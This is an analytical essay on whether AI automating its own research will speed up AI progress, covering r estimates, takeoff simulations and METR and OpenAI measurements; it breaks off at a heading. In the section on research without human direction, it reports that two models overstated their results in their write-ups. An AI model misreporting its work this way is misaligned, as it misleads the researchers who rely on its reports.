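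The planner counts all the benefits of research, including those that a company would lose to its competitors. An optional setting corrects for this by making the planner underestimate the effect of research spending. For example, if the planner treats each dollar of research spending as 25 cents, and progress grows with the square root of spending, it estimates that research is half as productive as it is. The planner then invests too little in research, as a company might.

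However, the AI workers in *GATE* do not do research. The planner buys research with money, and the current version leaves out the possibility that AI will automate it. *GATE* is therefore useful for comparing training AI with using it, but it cannot show how many AI workers should become researchers.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues summarise their 2026 model, in which AI workers do both research and ordinary production. Better technology makes AI workers more productive, and the extra output pays for more chips, which run more AI workers. Growth becomes explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually brings back more than a dollar of output. In the model, this happens once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, the long-run growth rate doubles.

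One analysis found that research matters much more for growth than its share of the economy suggests. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of goods and services. Chip technology has so far met much weaker diminishing returns than other fields, so extra research there keeps producing gains for longer.

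This comparison is between automating equal shares of the tasks in two sectors, and hardware research is a very small sector, so it does not mean that an AI worker is worth ten times as much there. It still weakens Erdil and Barnett's argument from past growth, because research that contributed little when people did it could contribute far more once its results helped to increase the number of researchers. But production remains part of the process because it pays for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that output can finance compute and data collection, which could relieve the shortages that hold research back.

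The 13% threshold generously assumes that the tasks only people can do never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important, though they find that AI could overcome them if it took over new tasks quickly enough. Even above the threshold, explosive growth could take many decades. But in one rough calculation without bottlenecks, fully automating software research and a small part of everything else made output infinite within six years.

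Davidson did not base any of these choices on profit in his 2023 takeoff model. He assumed that spending on AI would rise faster once companies and governments understood what it could do, and later called the model's lack of incentives a significant weakness. His forecasts therefore show what would happen if companies invested a certain amount, but not whether they would find investing that amount worthwhile.

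### Decisions that override profit

A company or government can also decide to keep AI out of research even when using it there would be profitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make AI more capable. He also proposed a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one.

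The old model can carry on with the research in the meantime, so a company loses less than the full waiting period. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast, then

progress lost, in days of work with the new model = waiting time × (1 − 1/*k*)

If *k* is 1.5, a 14-day wait loses about 5 days of progress and a 90-day wait loses 30. If *k* is 10, they lose about 13 and 81 days. The better a new model is at research, the more progress the wait loses, and the more reason people have to want time for checks.

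A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would also limit a developer to four to six large steps a year, however fast its AI researchers thought. But a developer could try to avoid the rule by taking many small steps, none of which produced a "much stronger" model. Whoever enforced the law would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed its wait.

Separately from the 14-day wait, Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a fifteenth of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and all work at other companies continue during the delay. Anthropic can also use the freed chips for other research,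 as OpenAI did with most of its freed chips when it restricted Astra.

Such a small effect helps to explain why companies want their rivals to slow down too. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not pace its development on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside it. The measures Anthropic announced a month later go somewhat further, but they are brief. Its founders could choose longer ones. A special class of shares gives them lasting control, so outside shareholders could not simply force the company to maximise profit.

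*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing what companies gain from each use of their resources. Governments would first define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI more quickly. In the earlier calculation, a tax or penalty that cut the value of a one-day lead from 3 days' revenue to 1.5 would raise customers' share of the chips from 29% to 45% and lower the research share of AI labour from 47% to 31%.

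Unlike a general pause, a policy that promotes wider use keeps the chips in use, and customers may even get more of them. But serving more customers also earns a company more money, which it can spend on chips for research a year or two later. The policy might therefore delay the risky research but make it larger when it resumes, unless the incentives stay in place. Moving AI copies to safety research avoids this problem, although some of what they discover may also make AI more capable.

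Regulators would also need to know what the copies were doing. A company can switch a copy from testing a model for dangerous behaviour to improving the model's training method just by changing the copy's instructions, and a record of chip use might look the same before and after. Fist and colleagues want companies to disclose much more about automated research before anybody tries to control its pace, and they are not sure that the benefits of controlling it would outweigh the harm from badly designed regulation. They warn that their preferred policy will be impossible without preparation now.

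## Whether the speed-up grows or fades

When AI systems do the research, each software improvement gives a company more, faster or more capable researchers on the same chips, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. If research labour grows fast enough to make up for this, progress keeps accelerating after the first speed-up; otherwise, the speed-up fades.

### Returns to software research

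Forecasters express this balance as a single number, the returns to software research, or r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Cumulative labour is all the research work done so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do.

Leaving aside the parallel penalty for now, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Suppose AI systems have just doubled the total amount of research ever done. Doubling the total again will take twice as much research. If r is 1, software has doubled once, so twice as many copies can work on the same chips, and they need as long as before. If r is 2, software has doubled twice, so there are four times as many copies, and they need only half as long. If r is 0.5, there are only 1.4 times as many copies, and they need 1.4 times as long.

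*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares this with human population growth. More people could grow more food, and some of them found better ways to farm. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, so r was above 1 on average. In any such process, r eventually falls below 1, for example as the process nears a physical limit.

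### How long each doubling takes

Davidson and Houlden turn r into a rule for how quickly the pace changes. In their main equation, the growth rate of software is proportional to

labour^(λα) × experiment compute^(λ(1 − α)) / software^β

where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. They hold experiment compute constant and assume that labour grows in proportion to software. Writing *p* for λα, the growth rate is then proportional to software^(*p* − β), and r equals *p*/β. It follows that

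next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/r − 1))

Whether doublings get shorter or longer depends on *r*, and *p* affects how quickly they do so. The table applies the rule with Davidson and Houlden's median *p* of 0.3. It starts from a doubling time of 11 days, which would result from their median first speed-up of 8, and includes no limit on how good software can get.

| r | Change with each doubling | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
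|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 189 days | 22 months |
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 40 days | 7.6 months |
| 1 | none | 11 days | 3.7 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 8 days | 3.2 months |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 3 days | 2.1 months |

A speed-up that fades can still bring a lot of progress. With r at 0.6, software doubles 15 times in about a year and a half before the pace falls back to where it started. At the old pace of one doubling every three months, even ten doublings would take 30 months.

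At 1.2, progress also accelerates more gently than the word "explosion" suggests, its pace doubling only after software has doubled 20 times. Still, the doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so the formula gives infinitely good software after about 11 months. Nobody expects that to happen, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling.

### How Davidson and Houlden reached 1.2

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in research effort with past growth in efficiency. If the number of researchers doubled twice while efficiency doubled three times, r would be 1.5. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They then make five adjustments:

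| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of the hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The fourth adjustment allows for the possibility that researchers found easy improvements each time larger computers became available. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it held the level of ability fixed, which removes this effect. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16. For the last adjustment, they assume r falls steadily to zero over ten tenfold improvements in software, about three of which will have happened by 2030.

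The answer depends most on the first adjustment, which doubles r by converting gains in capability into an equivalent number of extra copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. With 1.7, the same steps would give an r of 1.02, almost exactly at the threshold. They would give 1.5 with a factor of 2.5, and 0.6 without the adjustment.

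Davidson and Houlden allow for r being up to three times higher or lower than 1.2, which gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6. About 58% of their distribution is above 1. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software feedback alone would make progress accelerate at about 50%. The estimates of r they list for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems.

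### Newer estimates and the effect of growing compute

Ho and Whitfill repeated this kind of estimate for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured research effort from papers listed in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, and combined it with existing estimates of software progress. Because those estimates gave only one average growth rate per field, they used a Bayesian method, which starts with broad assumptions about the unknown values and narrows them to fit the data.

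The central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for image recognition is 1.26, with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09. For language models, it is 1.89, with an interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The interval for reinforcement learning is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language-model interval is entirely above 1, and it too depends on an imperfect count of research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which came largely from image recognition, so a count of language papers leaves out the work behind them.

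Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. This assumes today's doubling time of 4.5 months as the starting point and no initial speed-up. But the calculation uses the doubtful average λ of 1.40 from Ho and Whitfill's estimates. With the same r but *p* set at 0.3, the tenfold acceleration would take about six years. An estimate of r alone is therefore a poor guide to how soon progress would become very fast.

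A larger problem is that some of the gains credited to extra researchers may have come from extra chips. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that counts both, using data from OpenAI since late 2022. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold, and the training efficiency of language models about threefold. With compute weighted at two thirds, the estimated returns to all research inputs together are about 0.96.

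If compute then stopped growing, only labour, which has a third of the weight, would still contribute to the feedback. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below 1. This correction still assumes that σ is 1. If σ is lower, which Whitfill and Wu could neither establish nor rule out, a fixed supply of experiments would eventually stop the acceleration, however high r was.

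Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller correction for experiment compute, cutting r by only a quarter. They reason that companies could not run many more near-frontier experiments even as compute grew. If that is right, extra compute explains less of the past progress. But if compute helped in proportion to its weight, and grew as fast as the number of researchers, their α of 0.5 would imply cutting r in half. Their five adjustments would then bring r to about 0.8, and this difference alone would change the forecast from acceleration to a fading speed-up.

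### What the simulations found

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different values for *r*, *p*, the first speed-up and the ceiling on software. They held all compute constant and assumed that nobody pauses the research for safety checks or legal review, or to let people catch up. They also assumed that extra effective compute keeps making models more capable at the recent rate.

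Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling by comparing AI with people. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ to train. Allowing for error, they estimate that AI could make two to six tenfold gains in efficiency before it learns as efficiently as a person. They add another four to ten because AI could improve on human learning. For example, a brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, far fewer than developers would use to train a neural network of that size. The total is 6 to 16 tenfold gains, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. They describe much of this as guesswork.

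In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress speeds up while r is above 1 and slows down once it is below 1. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. With the model's median ceiling of 11 tenfold gains, progress would speed up for about the first two and then slow down.

They conclude that there is about a 60% chance of at least three years of overall AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. Software has recently produced half of overall progress, so three years of overall progress would require six years' worth of software progress.

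The first speed-up accounts for much of this result. If software progress became six times as fast and then stayed at that pace, a company would get three years of overall progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden's range for the first speed-up implies a 60% chance that it is at least sixfold. The table compares their results with a version in which the pace stays constant after the first speed-up.

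| Amount of AI progress | Davidson and Houlden's model | Constant pace after the first speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, the runs in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out those in which it slows or reaches the ceiling. The feedback matters much more for the chance of a short, extreme burst. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 could still accept the 60%, but would need to believe in a large initial speed-up.

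A version that starts with today's AI and builds up to full automation over five years gives 59% and 32% for the two one-year results. It starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling because researchers have not yet used up the improvements that come before full automation.

### How thinking speed enters the feedback

The model combines the number, speed and ability of AI researchers into a single amount of labour. Greenblatt separates them with a rough conversion, in which a millionfold gain in effective compute gives 1,000 times as many copies that think four times as fast and are more capable. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a company that began with 30,000 expert-level copies would end up with 30 million. The gap between each copy and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one.

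If λ applies only to headcount, having 1,000 times as many copies makes progress about 8 times as fast, and thinking four times as fast doubles that. Speed therefore contributes much less here than in the first speed-up, where it mattered more than headcount.

A company could choose to put more of its gains into speed. The next table uses Davidson and Houlden's median values (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6, β = 0.25) and assumes a doubling of software halves the compute each copy needs for the same work.

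| What the company gets from each doubling | r | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many copies | 1.2 | 3% less time |
| 1.4 times as many copies, 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 | 10% less time |
| The same number of copies, twice as fast | 2 | 16% less time |

Erdil's square-root rule suggests the case in the middle row is possible if the saving comes from making the model smaller. Halving the number of weights makes each copy about 1.4 times as fast and leaves enough compute to run 1.4 times as many copies. This is only an illustration, since Davidson and Houlden already count some gains in speed as extra copies. But it shows why a forecast that counts only copies can understate the feedback.

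Faster researchers still have to wait for their improvements to take effect. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time". Davidson and Houlden's equations treat the loop as continuous, so each small gain immediately helps produce the next. But a company that has to train a new model before it can benefit from a gain may wait months.

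Suppose each round doubles AI's research ability but can never take less than a month. Growth would then reach 4,096-fold a year and stay there. If each round also brought a larger gain than the last, progress would keep accelerating, but ability would still be finite at every date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that, in a similar model where improvements add to research labour only after a fixed delay, software never becomes infinite at a finite date, whatever the value of r.

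Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of training time by using some software gains to shorten training runs. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, training runs must become half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. This hardly changed the results, with a 57% chance of three years' progress within one year and a 19% chance of ten years' progress. But this version of the model lets training runs shrink without limit. A three-month run would have to take 11 days at eight times the old pace, and about a day and a half at 64 times.

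Ord thinks such a limit is likely. An AI can already rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly unless the model itself also improves. If he is right, faster thinking would shorten the loop until training took up most of the remaining time, and then make little further difference.

### More copies or more capable ones

All these values of r depend on counting greater ability as a larger number of copies. Ho and Whitfill object that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. Ord calls the process in models that count ability this way a labour explosion, because the amount of work grows but the intelligence behind it does not. He thinks the forecasts may therefore be too low, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that helped more than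 increasing the amount of work.

Intelligence is hard to put into the equations because nobody knows what doubling it means. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Past data can't settle the question, because all of it comes from human researchers, whose abilities vary far less than those of a series of AI systems might.

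Karthik Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, avoids part of this problem by separating two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much useful work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. His model assumes that people always have to do some of the tasks, although the share they do keeps shrinking.

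If AI became infinitely cheap to run, research output could rise only to

human researchers / (share of tasks that only people can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ here measures how easily more work on one task can make up for too little on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, a company with 100 researchers whose AI can do half of the tasks could never get more than the work of about 590 people, however many copies it ran. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 36,600.

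However, the company also needs enough labour to reach the higher limit. If its chips can run only the equivalent of 400 researchers, it has at most 500 researchers' worth of labour, counting its human researchers. When its AI becomes able to do more tasks, the same compute has to be spread over all of them. Reducing the compute each copy needs therefore helps only until the tasks that only people can do hold up progress, while making the copies more capable helps only until compute runs out. Progress can keep accelerating only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough.

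Tadepalli estimates a separate r for each. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems complete half the time, with length measured by how long the tasks take people. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He infers from the mix of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in task length to software and gets an r of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

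For efficiency, r is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, barely faster than the research workforce at about 2.4-fold. Both values were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 random combinations of the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain. His more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower value in 80% of cases.

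The efficiency figure combines four estimates of annual growth, ranging from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold. The lowest includes only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the cases where efficiency growth was in the fastest fifth, and in none where it was in the slowest fifth.

The model leaves out shortages of experiments, which could stop the acceleration even when both values are above 1. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task. It can't describe what happens once people have no tasks left, which is where Davidson and Houlden's simulations begin.

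## What laboratories have measured so far

So far, companies can measure only a stage before the first speed-up, in which people direct the research and AI agents do a growing part of the work. Two detailed sets of figures came out in November 2026, one about Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Some of these figures describe how much individual researchers get done, and others describe how fast the company's models improve. Researchers' output can rise much more than the pace of model improvement.

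### How fast Anthropic's models improve

From 12 August to 29 October, the nonprofit METR studied Anthropic's internal research data and interviewed about 15 key employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

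The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years up to October 2025.

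The result depends partly on unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three such models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributes the difference to the newer models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. A jump worth a year of ordinary progress would also double that year's total, but progress would return to its normal pace the next year. The unreleased models make that reading harder to defend, although one year is a short time in which to tell a single jump from a lasting change of pace.

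### How much of the doubling comes from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but calls this estimate very uncertain. Causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Reasoning models are one possible explanation for the speedup. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had been rising faster than a straight-line trend from 2023 onward would predict, apparently because of these models. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while even if AI does none of the research. Reasoning models first came out before October 2025, so their release alone can't explain why Anthropic sped up after that date, but later improvements to them may have helped.

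If growing compute accounted for about half of earlier progress and kept contributing at the same rate, software progress must have become three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. With 80% of that increase due to AI, AI alone made software progress about 2.6 times as fast. The same calculation converts METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress into a range of 1.5 to 4.2 for AI's effect on software.

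This has some bearing on the dispute about experiments, because with equal weights and σ at 0.5, extra labour alone could at most double software progress. The central estimate of 2.6 is above that limit, though part of the range is below it. Anthropic may also have been able to run many more experiments than before, since METR ruled out a faster increase only in training compute.

METR's researchers saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. They had little confidence in this conclusion because they changed their minds about particular bottlenecks several times as Anthropic gave them more detailed information. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

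### What outsiders can check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

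The published index could err in either direction. It covers tasks with easily verified results, where AI may have improved more than elsewhere. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. However, METR's summary mentions signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index has at times understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

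METR had reasons to be careful with this result. It accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Most of the project's staff now believe the pace has about doubled, but they still disagree among themselves.

Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR compared this public assessment with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

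### From individual productivity to company progress

Anthropic's staff reported a much higher figure for themselves. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

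Even if the answer of 12 were accurate, Anthropic's models would not improve 12 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt worked through a smaller claim in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain, and Greenblatt asked what it would mean if taken literally. The company would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it in exchange for technical staff who could do four hours' work in every hour, in meetings and in thought as well as in code. He estimated that this would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. The implied exponent on labour is

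ln 1.75 / ln 4 ≈ 0.40

which is a little below the 0.5 that Davidson and Houlden apply to thinking speed. Greenblatt did not believe the fourfold figure, and guessed that the real gain in labour was about 1.55-fold.

Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the figure would imply if each line were as useful and concise as before (Kwa, 2026). Under that assumption, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output in every economic model he tried.

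For example, suppose researchers used to split their time equally between coding and other work, and the two combine with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. Eight times as much code then produces 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. If σ is instead 0.5, coding has to become about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, because researchers end up spending most of their time on the other work. Their research output still rises about 2.7-fold.

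If the two halves had to grow in strict proportion, code could not have risen eightfold. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that researchers who wrote only the code they needed would at most have doubled it, because they would then be spending all their time on the other half. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that extra code can partly make up for other work, unless much of the extra code is padding or waste. If agents use twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the first calculation gives 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion.

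The table applies Greenblatt's exponent to all of these figures.

| Estimate of how much AI multiplies labour | Gain in labour | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own guess, April 2026 | 1.55× | 1.2× |
| Kwa, from code output, July 2026 | more than 2× | more than 1.3× |
| Anthropic's reported figure, April 2026 | 4× | 1.75× |
| Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 | about 6× | about 2× |
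| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | about 12× | 2.7× |

Twelvefold productivity is thus closer to METR's doubling than it sounds. METR estimates that 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, so AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.4, labour would have to increase 4.3-fold to produce that speedup, about a third of what staff reported. But the exponent is a forecaster's guess. If staff were right about their productivity, the exponent would be about 0.24, and extra labour would be worth less than Greenblatt thinks. Making every researcher think 30 times as fast would then speed up progress only 2.3 times, compared with 3.9 times at an exponent of 0.4. The published data can't show whether employees overrate their productivity or productivity matters less than forecasters assume.

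There are good reasons to suspect that people overrate how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, AI made experienced developers take 19% longer over their tasks, and their own estimates of the effect were unreliable. The tools have since improved too much for that slowdown to still apply, but nobody has shown that people have become better judges. Repeating the trial has become difficult. When METR tried, it lost some of the developers and tasks that probably gained most from AI, according to its February 2026 update. In May, METR reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and criticised the small sample and the way the company had framed the questions.

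People may also be thinking only of the tasks they give to AI. METR had a language model read 5,305 records of its technical staff's work with a coding agent in January 2026 and estimate how long each task would have taken without the agent. The estimated time savings for the seven people involved ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Someone who works 13 times as fast on half of her job, and no faster on the rest, finishes the whole job only 1.9 times as fast. Some of the tasks may also not have been worth doing by hand, in which case the agent saved less time than estimated. In a later survey, METR asked separately how much AI had increased people's speed and how much it had increased the value of their output.

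### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI has published more about its agents' work than about the pace of its models. It found that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks estimated to take four to eight hours.

A rough example shows how much such a change can matter. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent has failed. At a success rate of 23%, she spends 2.8 hours on average, so the agent hardly helps. At 46% she spends 2.1 hours and works about 1.4 times as fast, and at 79% she spends 1.1 hours and works 2.7 times as fast. In practice, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 72% of technical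 questions, 35% of attempts to launch training runs, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

These rates are not fully reliable. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The half-hour check in the example does not allow for that effort.

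The agents' running time has grown even faster than their success rate. It rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the November report. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, and a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 worth.

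People still supplied most of the main ideas. Researchers who worked on safety, or on improving models after the main training run, said that people had come up with all of the core ideas in their areas for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers on pretraining, the main phase of training, had developed some ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that Codex had suggested important ones. Another still trusted his own judgement over the agents' about which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

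OpenAI's models do not appear to be improving twice as fast as before. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the whole field since late 2024. The comparison probably understates any acceleration, because the estimate for the whole field already includes most of the recent period. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's doubling applies to the whole industry.

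### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

Taken literally, the second answer means that six people with agents are as productive as ten without them, so agents multiply the workforce by about 1.7. With a parallel exponent of 0.6, that has the same effect as everyone thinking 1.4 times as fast. By the same reasoning, an employee whose whole team became 12 times as productive should be willing to give up eleven of every twelve colleagues.

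Davidson and Houlden's research formula converts both answers into a gain in progress. A team that loses 40% of its people keeps 0.6^0.3, or 86%, of its pace, so agents that make up for the loss must multiply its pace by 1.17. A team that loses 30% of its compute keeps 0.7^0.5, or 84%, so the agents must multiply its pace by 1.20. These gains are surprisingly close, but they would be about as close if σ were 0.5 (1.18 and 1.21), so the answers provide little evidence on whether experiments will limit the gains from a much larger increase in labour.

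They do give some indication of the relative value of headcount and compute. If a team would be equally unhappy to lose 40% of its headcount or 30% of its compute, then 1% of its compute is worth about 1.4 times as much as 1% of its headcount. In the formula, that ratio is 0.5 to 0.3, or about 1.7.

The answers can also be compared with the cost of the agents. At list prices, the median researcher's use comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, six people with agents cost as much as ten without them if each person costs the company $900,000 a year. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own tokens, and senior researchers can cost more than $900,000, so the agents are probably worth the money. But the heaviest users raise average use well above the median, and the margin may be smaller for them.

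The survey may undervalue agents. Some respondents may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of none, and others may have been reluctant to trade away colleagues whose knowledge no agent has. But habit has the opposite effect, because a team that has reorganised its work around agents would lose more in the first three months without them than it would once it had adjusted. Asking about a trade-off is still better than asking "how much faster are you?", because it forces people to compare the agents with something whose value they know.

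### Research without a human researcher

Researchers have also tested what agents achieve without human direction. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and the method was not new to them.

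Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. In both tests, agents could write the code and run the experiments but fell short on the research itself. OpenAI's staff describe a similar division in their daily work.

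Both tests are small, and the first two models Epoch AI tested are older than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI were using internally by October. The tests also measure how far an agent gets alone, which can be a poor guide to how much it speeds up a person. An agent that achieves 15% of a gain unaided might achieve most of it if a researcher redirected it after seeing its first results. Testing newer models this way also raises a problem that Epoch AI ran into, because a published method soon becomes part of the next model's training data.

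Agents seem to do better on smaller problems. They have contributed to a public competition to train a 124-million-weight copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR takes the competition seriously because ideas from it, such as the Muon training method, have ended up in frontier-scale models. But the public record contains only the attempts that worked, the agents may have seen the relevant ideas in training, and methods for a tiny model may not matter for one a thousand times larger. In a later note, METR adds that few benchmarks of this kind compare agents with people who had more than a week on the same problem.

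### Speed and numbers in the same figures

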